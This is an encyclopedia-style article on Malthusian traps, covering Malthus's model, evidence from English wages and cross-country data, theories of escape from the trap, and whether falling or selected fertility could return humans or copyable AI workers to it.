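# Malthusian traps and the long-run future of an economy transformed by technology

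## What is a Malthusian trap?

A Malthusian trap is a state in which population growth absorbs every gain in productivity, so that income per head keeps returning to the level that just sustains the population. A better plough or a new crop makes people richer for a while, but then more children survive and more people share the same land. Some generations later, the population is larger but lives about as well as its ancestors did. The name comes from Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman and economist who set out the argument in 1798. Many economic historians think that nearly all human societies lived in such a state until about 1800, though how tightly it held is disputed. Work on the far future also uses the idea, because the same reasoning applies to any workers that can multiply, and AI systems or emulations (computer models of particular human brains) could multiply much faster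 than people do.

### Malthus's argument

Malthus published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* anonymously, as an answer to William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, two utopian writers who blamed human misery on bad government. The economic historian Gregory Clark explains in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a chapter of his book *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), that the dispute mattered because new institutions could not cure poverty if institutions had not caused it.

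The *Essay* argues that population, if unchecked, doubles every 25 years, while food production grows by at most its starting amount in the same time. If both start at 1 unit, after a century population would reach 16 units and food at most 5. Population growth must therefore be checked well before then. Malthus divided the possible checks into preventive checks, which lower births (mainly through late marriage), and positive checks, which raise deaths (through hunger, disease and war).

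The more durable part of the *Essay* is a story about feedback. Suppose that food which used to support seven million people must now feed seven and a half or eight. Labour is plentiful, so wages fall while food gets dearer. Couples put off marriage and population stops growing. Meanwhile cheap labour tempts farmers to break new ground and manure the old, until food per head is back where it began, and the round starts again. This story doesn't need food to grow along a straight line, which was only ever a rough guess. It needs three conditions:

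1. Population rises when income exceeds subsistence, and falls when income is below it.
2. Production depends on a fixed factor, an input such as land that investment cannot increase, so that each additional worker adds less than the one before.
3. Productivity grows more slowly than population is able to.

Diminishing returns are easiest to see on a farm. Clark imagines a peasant alone on fifty acres, who does best by letting cattle or sheep fend for themselves. A second worker makes it possible to keep milk cows. More workers can plough and sow grain, and still more can tend the land like a garden, weeding by hand and manuring carefully. Output per acre rises at every stage, but output per person falls.

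*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) lists only the first two conditions as necessary for its predictions. Those two are enough because its predictions concern the effects of a given improvement in technology, and population can catch up with any single improvement given enough time. The limit on productivity growth starts to matter when improvements keep coming.

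### The model in steps

Write Y for total output, A for productivity, T for land and L for population, which here is also the workforce. The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how much land matters to production. Then

Y = A T^a L^(1−a)

Doubling land and people together doubles output, while doubling people alone raises it by less. Dividing by L gives income per head:

y = A (T/L)^a

Population grows while y is above subsistence income, s, and shrinks while y is below it, so it comes to rest only where y = s. Solving for L gives the population at that point:

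L = T (A/s)^(1/a)

With 100 units of land, a subsistence income of 10, A = 10 and a = 0.5, the population settles at 100. If A doubles, those 100 people at first have an income of 20, twice subsistence, so the population grows. When it reaches 400, income is 20 × (100/400)^0.5, which is 10 again. Productivity has doubled, but nobody is better off than before. The population has to quadruple because, with a = 0.5, income is inversely proportional to the square root of the population. If land mattered less, the population would grow even more before income fell back to subsistence. With a = 0.1, doubling productivity makes the population about a thousand times as large.

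The formula for L contains both technology and land, but the resting income is simply s. Ashraf and Galor get the same separation out of household choices. In their model each adult spends a fixed share of income on children, and each child costs a fixed amount. If the share is one fifth and a child costs 100, then an adult with an income of 500 raises exactly one successor, and the population is steady at that income whatever the state of technology. (They treat productivity as an improvement to the land, inside the power, so that doubling their A only doubles the population. With a = 0.5, doubling their A raises the output of given land and labour by about 41%, so the two versions agree.)

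Their equations also indicate how long the temporary rise in income lasts. With a = 0.5, an income that starts at twice the subsistence level is 41% above it after one generation, 19% above after two and 9% above after three. People living through the first decades of such a boom would have little reason to think they were in a trap.

Now suppose productivity grows at a steady rate g instead of jumping once. Crowding reduces income growth by a times the rate of population growth, so income stays constant when population grows at g/a. *Ancient Economies* (2019), a set of teaching notes, derives the same balance in different symbols. There, output per worker is constant when population grows at γh, where h is how fast the efficiency of labour would grow if population were constant, and γ corresponds to 1/a. A population with income exactly at subsistence, s, doesn't grow, so income must be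 somewhat above s for the balance to hold.

How far income settles above subsistence depends on how strongly family size responds to income. Under Ashraf and Galor's household rule, an income 10% above subsistence produces a next generation 10% larger. With a = 0.5, population must grow 0.1% a year to offset productivity growth of 0.05% a year. That is roughly 2.5% per 25-year generation, so income settles about 2.5% above subsistence. If productivity grows 0.5% a year, income settles about 28% above subsistence. Even the smaller of these growth rates is fast by the standards of the distant past. Clark's figures for world population, about 0.1 million in 130,000 BC and 770 million in 1800, imply average population growth of less than 0.01% a year.

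But there is a limit to how fast a population can grow. If the limit is Malthus's doubling every 25 years, about 2.8% a year, then with a = 0.5 population growth can offset productivity growth of up to 1.4% a year. At 2% productivity growth, income per head would rise by 0.6% a year for as long as the growth lasted, even if everyone had as many children as they could. An economy can therefore leave the trap if productivity growth, g, exceeds a times the maximum rate of population growth. It can also leave if people stop having more children as they get richer, in which case productivity growth doesn't have to exceed that threshold.

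### Wages and rent

The calculation above assumes that workers share the whole output, but in most settled societies they did not. In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo studied an economy of landlords and hired labourers. The preface divides the produce of the earth into rent for the owner of the land, profit for the owner of capital and wages for the labourer. The simple model has no capital, so output is divided only into rent and wages.

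In a competitive market, a hired worker's wage equals the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more worker, because employers gain by hiring until the next worker would add no more than the wage. The marginal product is below the average, since each new worker joins others on land that is already crowded. In the formula, it is (1 − a) times output per head. Wages therefore take a share 1 − a of output, and the remaining share, a, goes to the owners of the fixed factor as rent.

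If landowners keep the rent, the number of children workers can raise depends on their wage, and population stops growing when the wage, rather than average income, has fallen to s. The table compares this case with the one in which workers share everything. Both cases use the same land, a subsistence income of 10 and a = 0.5. The head count excludes landowners, who are assumed to be few.

| | Population | Total output | Output per head | Income of a worker | Rent kept by landowners |
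|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers share all output, A = 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Workers share all output, A = 20 | 400 | 4,000 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Landowners keep the rent, A = 10 | 25 | 500 | 20 | 10 | 250 |
| Landowners keep the rent, A = 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 20 | 10 | 1,000 |

If the economy includes landowners, doubling productivity quadruples rent but doesn't change the wage. Such an economy can be technically advanced and have many very rich people while its workers live at subsistence. Average income is also a poor guide to how most people live. Clark puts land rents and capital income at perhaps half of all income in settled agrarian societies, and estimates that if an elite took all of it, income per person would be twice what it would be under equal sharing. The table shows the same doubling, with no gain for workers.

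The table implies that giving workers the land would not make them richer in the very long run, because population would grow from 25 to 100, until each worker was back at 10. Clark concludes that the more equally a society spreads its rents, the more they go into a larger population, whereas an elite can enjoy them while leaving everyone else little or no worse off. Ricardo used much the same reasoning against the English poor laws, which he thought made children cheaper to have by giving relief to poor families. But the workers who first receive the land are richer, probably for a few generations, and the end state contains four times as many people. The result also depends entirely on the assumption that workers turn extra income into extra surviving children.

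### What "subsistence" means

In the Malthusian model, subsistence income is the income at which a population neither grows nor shrinks. It can be a good deal higher than subsistence in the everyday sense of having barely enough to eat. Ricardo similarly defined the natural price of labour as the price that lets labourers subsist and "perpetuate their race, without either increase or diminution". According to *The Malthusian Trap*, a short online introduction, Malthus revised his model in the second edition of the *Essay* to let subsistence income vary between countries, but kept the feedback loop.

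Clark's example is England, where population was stable around both 1400 and 1650, so incomes were by definition at subsistence both times. An unskilled farm labourer's daily wage bought about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and about nine in 1650. Subsistence income was therefore twice as high at the first date as at the second, and at both it was far more than the two pounds a day that would have kept him alive and fit for work.

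The income at which the population stabilises depends on the birth and death rates at each level of income. If custom delays marriage, fewer children are born at each income, and the population stabilises while people are still fairly well off. Higher mortality also raises income. War, disease and bad sanitation therefore raise material living standards in the long run, because they reduce competition for land, while public granaries and clean habits lower them. But welfare also depends on how long people live. In a stable population, life expectancy at birth is the inverse of the birth rate, so a society with 33 births per thousand people a year has a life expectancy of about 30 years, and one with 20 births has 50. A society that becomes richer through disease therefore has shorter lives. In this model, only a reduction in births at each income raises both income and life expectancy.

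Waste, on the other hand, leaves the average person no poorer in the long run. Clark imagines a king who taxes everyone a tenth of average income and spends it on palaces. At first people are poorer, and more of them die. Population falls until those who remain earn enough to pay the tax and keep their old income. In the example economy with a = 0.5 and shared output, a 10% tax eventually reduces the population by 19%, and income after tax returns to its original level.

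### Famines, iron laws and other kinds of poverty

A Malthusian trap is a resting point, where a society can stay for centuries without a famine if late marriage keeps its numbers down. People often use "Malthusian" for something else, a catastrophe in which population outruns food and then collapses. Malthus invited this by writing of "gigantic inevitable famine" as nature's last resort. But the basic model doesn't produce a crash. In Ashraf and Galor's version, a population below its resting level climbs towards it more and more slowly and never overshoots. A collapse requires an added factor, such as a run of bad harvests, soil that wears out, or a long delay before births respond to scarcity.

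A sudden fall in population also raises income per head for a time, since the survivors have more land each. With a = 0.5, a plague that kills a third of the population raises income per head by about 22%. According to Ashraf and Galor, the Black Death of 1348–1350 cut population and temporarily raised incomes, and the higher incomes then brought population back up.

*Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits*, from the free economics curriculum CORE Econ, gives an example in which 200 farmers each produce 855 kg of grain and need 500 kg to subsist. Each has a surplus of 355 kg, so famine is not imminent. But average output will still fall toward 500 kg as the population grows, because each additional farmer lowers the average.

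The "iron law of wages" is closer to the Malthusian trap. Ferdinand Lassalle, a German socialist, popularised the phrase in the 1860s for the claim that wages always tend towards the minimum that keeps a worker alive. This claim omits most of the trap's qualifications. The trap holds only under certain conditions, and subsistence may be well above the physical minimum. Ricardo, whom people often credit with the law, thought that in an improving society the market wage could stay above its natural level indefinitely, as long as capital and demand for labour kept growing. A wage law also applies only where there are employers, whereas Clark bases his model on income per person so that it covers foragers, who had no labour market.

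Other forms of poverty can resemble a Malthusian trap but have different cures. In a slump, people are poor because spending is too low, which leaves workers and land idle. More spending can put them back to work. In a Malthusian trap, everyone may be working and all the land may be in use, but the marginal worker still adds only enough output to support one worker. Poverty can also come from too little saving. In the growth model named after the economist Robert Solow, an economy settles where investment just replaces worn-out capital and equips new workers, so a country that saves little stays poor. *Malthus and Solow* compares the two models by treating capital as a population, with investment as its birth rate and depreciation as part of its death rate. A permanent rise in saving makes people in a Solow economy permanently richer, but in a Malthusian economy the extra capital, like any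 other improvement in productivity, ends up supporting more people at the old income.

### Any worker that can be multiplied

The formulas don't require L to be a human population. Clark argues that the same laws govern animals and plants, with habitat quality in place of technology, and cites a forty-year study of wildebeest in which undernutrition caused 75% of deaths. The trap doesn't require wages or an understanding of population growth, only that the animals breed when there is grass and that the grass is limited.

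In general terms, the first condition is that the number of workers rises whenever a worker produces more than its upkeep, meaning the resources needed to keep it in existence and working. The second is that some input the workers need, perhaps land or available energy, cannot grow with their numbers. The third is that productivity rises too slowly to outpace population growth. For humans, the first condition operates through marriage, birth and death. For machines, it could operate through owners' decisions, if they make another copy whenever it would earn more than it costs to run. The population could then grow without anyone wanting it to be larger. Machine populations can also probably grow much faster than human ones, which makes it harder for productivity to keep ahead.

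The question belongs to macrostrategy, the study of how present choices and large-scale trends affect the very long-run future, because a stable state can last so long. The trap is stable in that the economy moves back towards it after any disturbance, such as a plague or an invention. Nothing similar returns an economy to growth, and growth has so far been brief. In the timeline of the most developed economies in Özak's lecture slides, *The Malthusian Hypothesis*, the Malthusian epoch takes up 99.8% of the last 200,000 years, and modern growth, which begins in the 1870s, takes up 0.1%. If growth continued for another thousand years and then gave way to a settled state lasting a million, nearly all future years, and quite possibly nearly all future lives, would fall in the settled state. Income in that state would then matter more than how rich anyone became beforehand. But the trap is stable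 only as long as workers multiply when they can afford to and the fixed factor stays fixed, and a civilisation that can foresee the trap may be able to change the first of these conditions.

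## Was the world before 1800 in a trap, and how did it get out?

The Malthusian model predicts that wages rise after a plague and fall again as the population recovers. Medieval England is a good place to test this. Its wage records go back to 1209, and in 1348 the Black Death killed about a third of its people for reasons that had little to do with the state of the economy.

### Wages before and after the plague

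Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, used building workers' wages to track English living standards over eight centuries. Real wages, meaning what wages can buy, had no trend before 1800 but swung widely. In a later version of the series, they rose between about 1300 and 1450, fell until 1600, recovered somewhat in the seventeenth century and stayed flat in the eighteenth.

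Until the seventeenth century, wages and population in England moved in opposite directions. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin*, plot Clark's wage series against population for each decade from 1250 to 1860. Plague kept returning after 1348, and by 1450 England had about half as many people as in 1300 and much higher wages. Then the population recovered and wages fell. In the 1630s both were almost exactly where they had been in the first decade of the fourteenth century.

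That return suggests that the economy had moved up a fixed curve and back down it. If the English had become more productive in the meantime, the same number of people on the same land should have earned more in 1630 than in 1300, but they didn't.

Bouscasse and colleagues measure the curve's slope by comparing the 1340s with the 1360s. They skip the 1350s because a statute of 1351 tried to hold wages at pre-plague levels. They estimate a slope of 0.70, compared with 0.5 in the previous section's examples, so a population 10% smaller goes with a wage about 8% higher. If land and labour are poor substitutes, as other research suggests, land's share of output could have been 0.46 rather than 0.70 and still produced this slope.

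This kind of evidence can become circular. No continuous series of national population figures exists before 1540, so Clark estimated earlier numbers from village and manor records, and in *The long march of history* (2007) he argues for a peak of nearly 6 million around 1300. But his finished series relies on assumptions about productivity, so it can't show whether productivity grew. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore use only the underlying trend in the village and manor records. Their productivity estimates hardly changed when they tried a rival set of population figures that is a good deal lower for the early decades.

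### Better land, more people

England's plagues are evidence only of what happens in one country when the population falls. Ashraf and Galor test the model's prediction about better technology across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. In a trap, places with better land or more advanced technology should have more people per square kilometre but roughly the same income per head.

Ashraf and Galor's main measure of technology is the number of years since a country's people took up farming. Societies that farmed early tended to be ahead in writing, metalwork and transport many centuries later. But some unknown advantage might have caused both early farming and dense population later. Ashraf and Galor therefore also predict when farming began from the number of wild plant and animal species in each region that people could have domesticated, which was a matter of luck.

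Across 147 countries in 1500, a 1% longer history of farming was associated with a 1.09% higher population density, and 1% more productive land with a 0.58% higher density. The estimated effect of farming history rises to 2.08% when the wild species are used to predict when farming began, in the 96 countries with the necessary data.

Income estimates exist for far fewer countries, and the table uses only those so that both outcomes come from the same sample. Each entry is the percentage change associated with a 1% increase in the factor in the column heading.

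| Year | Countries | Farming history: density | Farming history: income | Land productivity: density | Land productivity: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 1000 | 26 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| 1500 | 31 | 1.34 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

All the effects on density are statistically significant, but none of the effects on income are. In the central estimates for 1500, a country that had farmed twice as long as another had about two and a half times the population density and a 12% higher income.

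The pattern matches the model's prediction, but the income results come from about thirty countries. With a sample that small, an effect that is "not significantly different from zero" could still be large. The margin of error for 1500 is wide enough that doubling a country's farming history could have made it a third richer. Ashraf and Galor also considered whether Angus Maddison, who compiled the income estimates, had filled gaps by assuming a Malthusian world, which he denied. When they gave more weight to countries with more income data, the effect of farming history on income in the year 1000 rose to 0.12 and became weakly significant, though it was still much smaller than the effect on population density.

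The population figures are shaky too. They come from a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and many are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy, so some of the link between technology and density may reflect what they expected to find. Ashraf and Galor note that the atlas's totals are close to those in other studies, but totals can agree even when the figures for individual countries are wrong. Still, the errors would have to be very large for technology to have affected income as much as density. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that technology raised density more than income, though the exact difference is unknown.

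### How tightly did the trap hold?

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that England's population growth responded only weakly to income, so any Malthusian adjustment would have taken a very long time. A doubling of real income raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. The lower figure comes from their baseline, which assumes that people worked the same number of days every year. Its margin of error includes zero, so population growth may not have responded to income at all. The higher figure comes from a version that allows days worked to vary, and there the response is clearly positive.

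The half-life of a shock is the time it takes for a population to recover half of its loss and for wages to lose half of their gain. Before the Industrial Revolution, it was 356 years in the baseline and 115 years when the number of days worked could vary. Two earlier studies of England, using data from 1540 onward, found half-lives of 107 and 431 years. In the previous section's simple household model, half the gap closed in one generation.

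If a plague left workers with twice the subsistence income, a half-life of 115 years would mean that their descendants still earned 41% above subsistence after 115 years and 19% above it after 230. With the longer half-life, incomes would take three and a half centuries to fall to 41% above subsistence. For anyone alive at the time, income above subsistence would have been normal. In England, high wages lasted even longer than a single shock would explain, because disease and other misfortunes kept reducing the population until about 1500.

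A slow response also allows technology to hold incomes up. The previous section showed that income settles somewhat above subsistence when productivity keeps growing. In the model of Bouscasse and colleagues, the gap is

ln(w/s) = g/(ae)

where w is the wage at which the economy settles, s is the wage it would settle at without productivity growth, g is productivity growth per decade, a is the importance of land and e is the response of population growth to income. With a = 0.49 and e = 0.09, their estimates for England before industry, productivity growth of 3% per decade eventually doubles the wage, and 6% quadruples it.

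A weak trap is compatible with the golden ages that critics have long cited as proof that there was no trap. Historians have identified several periods in which living standards rose for a long time, including in ancient Greece and Rome, Song China and seventeenth-century Holland. In a weak trap, modest progress for a few centuries could keep wages well above subsistence, and they would drift back down once progress stopped. However, a model that allows for both stagnation and centuries of prosperity is harder to refute with wage data alone.

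England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. The population rule that Bouscasse and colleagues estimated reproduces most of that increase when they feed in actual wages and days worked. A weak response to income was evidently enough to produce very rapid population growth, because incomes had risen a good deal once people worked more days.

The weak response in England is consistent with Ashraf and Galor's results, since they compare societies that had been farming for thousands of years, long enough for even a slow adjustment to be mostly complete. But England may not be typical, because land seems to limit output most strictly where the climate suits crops such as wheat and rye, and less strictly where it suits rice or cassava.

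### Whose wages, and how poor?

Most of this evidence depends on what a few kinds of worker earned per day. Judy Stephenson, an economic historian, has argued that wage series taken from the accounts of institutions such as Greenwich Hospital overstate builders' earnings by 20–30%. In *Real Wages Once More*, Allen (2017) finds this unpersuasive and argues that any corrections would not significantly change how English wages compared with those elsewhere.

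If Stephenson were right and the error were the same in every century, workers would have been poorer than the series suggests, but the rise after the plague and the later fall would look the same. An error that changed over time would distort the trend. Bouscasse and colleagues make a similar point about employers who paid workers less than their marginal product. If that gap slowly narrowed as the labour market became freer, their method would count the narrowing as productivity growth.

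Changes in the number of days worked are a bigger problem. The daily wage rose by 161% between the 1270s and the 1440s. But according to estimates by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, people worked about a third fewer days, so real income rose by only 70%. Workers apparently took much of their gain as free time. By the early seventeenth century they were working as many days as before, and the number kept rising afterwards. This could help explain why Clark's wages have no trend while estimates of GDP per person by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues grow slowly from 1270 onwards. Other researchers have found only modest changes in days worked, and the question remains open.

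According to a Hoover Institution essay based on the work of Bouscasse and colleagues, the vast majority of humanity lived in extreme poverty in the early nineteenth century, compared with less than 10% today. This poverty is compatible with a Malthusian trap but isn't evidence for one, because subsistence income in the Malthusian model need not be low.

### When growth began

In the seventeenth century, English wages began to exceed the level that their earlier relationship with population would predict. Clark dates this break to around 1640. Bouscasse and colleagues date it to about 1600 and find no productivity growth before then, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860.

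The date of the break is uncertain. The simplest version of their model gives a 59% probability that it came before 1640 and a 73% probability that it came before 1680. The estimate of no growth before 1600 is also uncertain, since the margin of error allows for growth of a few tenths of a percent per decade.

Estimates also differ on how far productivity had risen by the mid-nineteenth century. A later productivity series by Clark implies that England was no more productive then than in the fifteenth century. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate a rise of 95% between 1500 and 1850, and attribute the disagreement to differences in data and method. Clark calculates productivity from changes in what labour, land and capital earn, whereas they infer it mainly from wages and population. Their figure fits better with Robert Allen's estimate that productivity in farming alone rose by 162%.

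Either date puts the start of growth well before the steam engine and before the Glorious Revolution of 1688. That revolution gave Parliament more power, and some economists credit it with making property secure. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest looking at earlier changes, such as the spread of printing and literacy, the sale of monastic land after the Reformation, and overseas trade. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. But a date can only narrow the list of causes, because several of these changes happened at about the same time.

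### Three accounts of the escape

The trap has three conditions: population rises with income, production depends on a fixed factor, and productivity grows more slowly than population can. Three well-known theories of the escape each focus on a different condition.

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea once somebody has had it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large produces twice as many ideas, and productivity grows twice as fast. This gives g = qL, where q measures inventiveness per person. In a Malthusian trap population grows at g/a, so its growth rate is (q/a)L, which is proportional to its size. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. A world that looks stagnant for most of its history can therefore speed up until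 productivity grows too fast for births to keep up, and the trap's condition of slow productivity growth no longer holds.

Ashraf and Galor report that Kremer found the growth rate of world population to be proportional to its level throughout human history. They add that he assumed the effect of technology on population, so his result doesn't test whether there was a trap. His theory also has trouble explaining the timing of growth in England, which had about as many people in 1630 as in 1300. If population size mattered, it must have been the population of a wider world with which England exchanged goods and ideas.

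*Malthus to Solow* (2002), by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, models an economy that escapes the trap when production no longer depends on land, the fixed factor. The economy has two ways of producing goods, an old one that needs land and a new one that needs only labour and capital. At first the new method is too unproductive to use, so everyone depends on land and the economy stays in the trap. Both methods improve over time, and the new one eventually becomes profitable. As production shifts to it, additional workers no longer have to share a fixed amount of land, and population growth stops pulling wages down.

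English energy use shifted in this way. In 1560 draught animals, human muscle and firewood supplied 88% of the energy in England and Wales, and all three need land for food, fodder or trees. By 1850 coal supplied 92% of a total that was 28 times as large. Bouscasse and colleagues use land rents to estimate the effect on the whole economy. After 1760 labour and capital grew enormously while rents rose only modestly, which would be hard to explain if land were still as scarce an input as before. They conclude that the importance of land, a, fell from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860. If they hold a constant, they need productivity growth of 16% per decade in the nineteenth century, rather than 5%, to explain the rise in wages.

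Oded Galor and David Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000) focuses on the link between income and births. In their model a larger population speeds up technical progress, as it does in Kremer's, and faster progress makes education more valuable, because educated people cope better with change. Parents with limited time and money must choose between many children and well-educated ones. Early on, rising incomes let them afford more of both. Later the return to education rises enough that they have fewer children and spend more on each, and higher incomes no longer lead to a larger population.

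Something like this happened in the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Deaths generally fell first, so populations grew quickly until births followed. According to Bouscasse and colleagues, the relationship between income and fertility turned negative in the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries, perhaps because education became more valuable and women gained more say within marriage. But this change came more than two centuries after English productivity began to grow, so it can't have started the growth. Clark also argues that builders' wages, including the extra pay for skilled men, conflict with theories that explain the Industrial Revolution by investment in education.

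The theories are compatible, and the English evidence suggests that productivity growth came first, land became less important after 1760, and smaller families came last.

### Did the escape need smaller families?

English wages could rise while the population was still growing very fast because land had become less important. Between 1740 and 1860 the population grew by 10.4% per decade. Had the importance of land stayed at 0.54, productivity would have had to grow by about 5.3% per decade just to keep wages from falling, which is slightly more than England achieved even after 1810. With the importance of land at 0.29, about 2.9% was enough. These figures therefore don't establish that England needed fewer births as well as faster innovation.

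Between 1730 and 1800, before land lost its importance, real wages fell slightly even though productivity was rising. Bouscasse and colleagues think population growth is enough to explain this, whereas Friedrich Engels blamed capitalists for keeping the gains of early industry.

They also calculate that wages would eventually have risen 18-fold without the demographic transition, with population still responding to income as before. This assumes that land was as unimportant as in 1860 (0.22 in the version with varying days) and that productivity grew by 6% per decade.

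But the result depends on population responding only weakly to income. English families didn't need to have fewer children as they grew richer, as long as they didn't have many more. If a 10% higher income had produced a 10% larger next generation, as in the household model of the previous section, the same progress would only have doubled wages.

Wages would stop rising after the 18-fold increase because population growth would have caught up with productivity growth. The population would then have to double about every 25 years, the rate Malthus thought possible for an unchecked population. At that rate, 20 million people would become roughly 300 million in a century. The demographic transition removed this limit on wages by breaking the link between income and births, so wages could keep rising as long as productivity did.

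## Could biological humans fall back into the trap?

English wages could keep rising once people stopped having more children as they grew richer, but that change in behaviour need not last. Biological humans would fall back into the trap only if population grew again and productivity grew too slowly to make up for the crowding.

In the earlier model, income per head falls when productivity growth is less than *a* times population growth, where *a* is the importance of land. If *a* is 0.29, as it was in England by 1860, a population growing 2% a year needs productivity growth of about 0.6% a year to keep income per head from falling. So a baby boom in a fast-growing economy isn't a trap, nor is a stagnant economy if its population is steady.

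### A shrinking population

At present, lasting population growth looks unlikely. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. In 2024, the United Nations put the world average at about 2.25 and projected that the population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. *What is driving the global decline of human fertility?*, a 2024 review, cites recent projections of 1.66 to 1.75 children per woman by 2100. The United States was already below that range in 2023, at a record low of 1.62, according to *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026).

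At 1.66 children per woman, each generation is about a fifth smaller than the one before, and the population eventually shrinks by about 0.7% a year. After a thousand years at that rate, ten billion people would become about nine million. Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, argue that fertility rates now normal in much of the world would cause a faster and deeper decline than most people realise. They worry that a small population would be more vulnerable to extinction, which is nearly the opposite of Malthus's worry.

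A later recovery in births would stop the population's decline but not reverse it. *Long-term population projections* (2024) models a world in which fertility settles at a low level and then climbs back to replacement. If the climb begins in 2125, how low fertility was beforehand makes fairly little difference to the final population. If it begins in 2175 after a period of very low fertility, the population settles at 2 to 4 billion instead of around 8 billion. In the central case, each year of delay makes the final population about 0.7% smaller.

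Fewer people may also mean fewer new ideas. Charles Jones works out the consequences in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), using the same assumption as Kremer's theory in the previous section, that productivity growth is proportional to the number of people. If population shrinks at a constant rate, productivity growth shrinks with it, and the total gain from then on is finite. Productivity ends up at

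A₀ × e^(g/d)

where A₀ is productivity at the start, g is its initial growth rate and d is the rate of population decline. With g at 1% and d at 0.7%, productivity rises about fourfold and then stops. If ideas also get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, the gain is smaller, perhaps less than twofold.

Jones's basic model doesn't include land. If it included land as a fixed factor, a shrinking population would leave more land for each person, so income per head could rise slowly even after new ideas stopped coming. Such stagnation would remove the productivity growth that has so far protected wages, though it isn't itself a Malthusian trap. If the population later started to grow again, it would have plenty of land at first, but once land became scarce there would be little to keep wages from falling.

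### Selection for large families

The usual reason to doubt that low fertility will last is that people with few children leave few descendants. The economist Robin Hanson makes this case in *Future Fertility*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Some groups, such as the Hutterites and the Mormons, have more children than their neighbours and are slowly becoming a larger share of the population. The more closely children match their parents' fertility, whether through genes or upbringing, the more such groups will dominate. Hanson expects that, over a thousand to a million years, a substantial part of humanity will come to have an inherited inclination to double its numbers at least every century.

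He doesn't claim to know which groups will win, since any of them may split up or assimilate. The argument requires only that enough people can freely choose how many children to have, at something near the real cost. The general idea is older than his post. Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart applied natural selection to inherited economic preferences in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990).

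Suppose that a group makes up 1% of the population and grows 2% a year, while everyone else declines by 0.5% a year. Total population falls by roughly a third over about 130 years, by which time the group makes up a fifth of it, and then starts to rise. After about 185 years the group is half of the population, and from then on its behaviour largely determines what happens to the population as a whole. Data on total population alone would show more than a century of decline before any sign of a recovery.

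*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) adds this kind of selection to the United Nations' projection method. It uses a heritability of 0.3, meaning genetic differences account for 30% of the variation in family size within a population. Before the demographic transition, heritability seems to have been close to zero, because selection had already removed most of the relevant variation. Contraception and new ways of living then made other inherited differences matter, such as how much people want children.

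Fertility rises surprisingly fast in Collins and Page's equation because large families contain more children, so the average child comes from a larger family than the average woman has. This effect has little to do with genetics. If one woman has one child and another has three, the average is two children per woman, but the average child comes from a family of 2.5. With the spread of family sizes that Collins and Page assume, the difference is always one child. At a heritability of 0.3, each generation therefore has 0.3 more children per woman than the last, and nothing in the equation stops the rise.

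This raises their projection of world fertility in 2095–2100 from 1.82 to 2.21, and of world population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. In Europe, a long decline turns into renewed growth.

But they assume that no new way of life will push fertility down again, though they acknowledge that attractive virtual reality or changes in work could do so. Heritability can also change within a few decades, as it did in Denmark, so the figure of 0.3 may not hold for long. In addition, the older projection they use for comparison puts world fertility at 1.82 by the end of the century, which is higher than the more recent projections above.

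### How closely do children follow their parents?

In the worked example, everyone born into the fast-growing group stays in it, but real groups lose members, and the losses can matter more than the births. At 2% a year, the group grows by 81% in a 30-year generation. The table shows what happens if some of each generation leave and adopt everyone else's habits.

| Share of each generation that leaves | Growth per year | Size after 300 years, compared with the start |
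|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 380 times |
| 30% | 0.8% | 11 times |
| 45% | about 0 | about the same |
| 50% | −0.3% | 0.4 times |

A group can thus have far more children than it needs to replace itself and still die out. Arenberg and colleagues (2022) give the general condition in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. A woman replaces herself by having one daughter, so if nobody joins from outside, a high-fertility group shrinks whenever the number of daughters per woman, multiplied by the share who keep their mothers' habits, is less than one.

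They also give an example in which people move both ways between two groups. Women in the first group have 1.2 daughters on average, and women in the second have 0.33. Four fifths of the first group's daughters stay in it, and a quarter of the second group's daughters switch to the first. Mothers and daughters closely resemble each other in fertility, and high-fertility women eventually make up about three quarters of the population, but the population still shrinks by about 1.3% per generation.

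The example shows that family resemblance in fertility doesn't guarantee growth, but the population would grow if the first group kept 82% of its daughters instead of 80%. Small differences in how well a community keeps its young people could therefore decide the outcome, and nobody can forecast those differences for the centuries ahead.

*Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* finds that people have about 4% more children for each additional sibling, or 0.08 more for someone who would otherwise have two. In the equation used by Collins and Page, someone from a family with one more child than average has 0.3 more children. If 0.08 is nearer the truth, selection raises fertility about a quarter as fast, and fertility would take around 180 years instead of 45 to return from 1.66 to replacement.

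The two figures measure slightly different things. Many heritability estimates come from twin studies, which compare people of the same age, whereas parents and children grow up in different circumstances. The resemblance between parents and children is probably the better guide for forecasting the next few generations.

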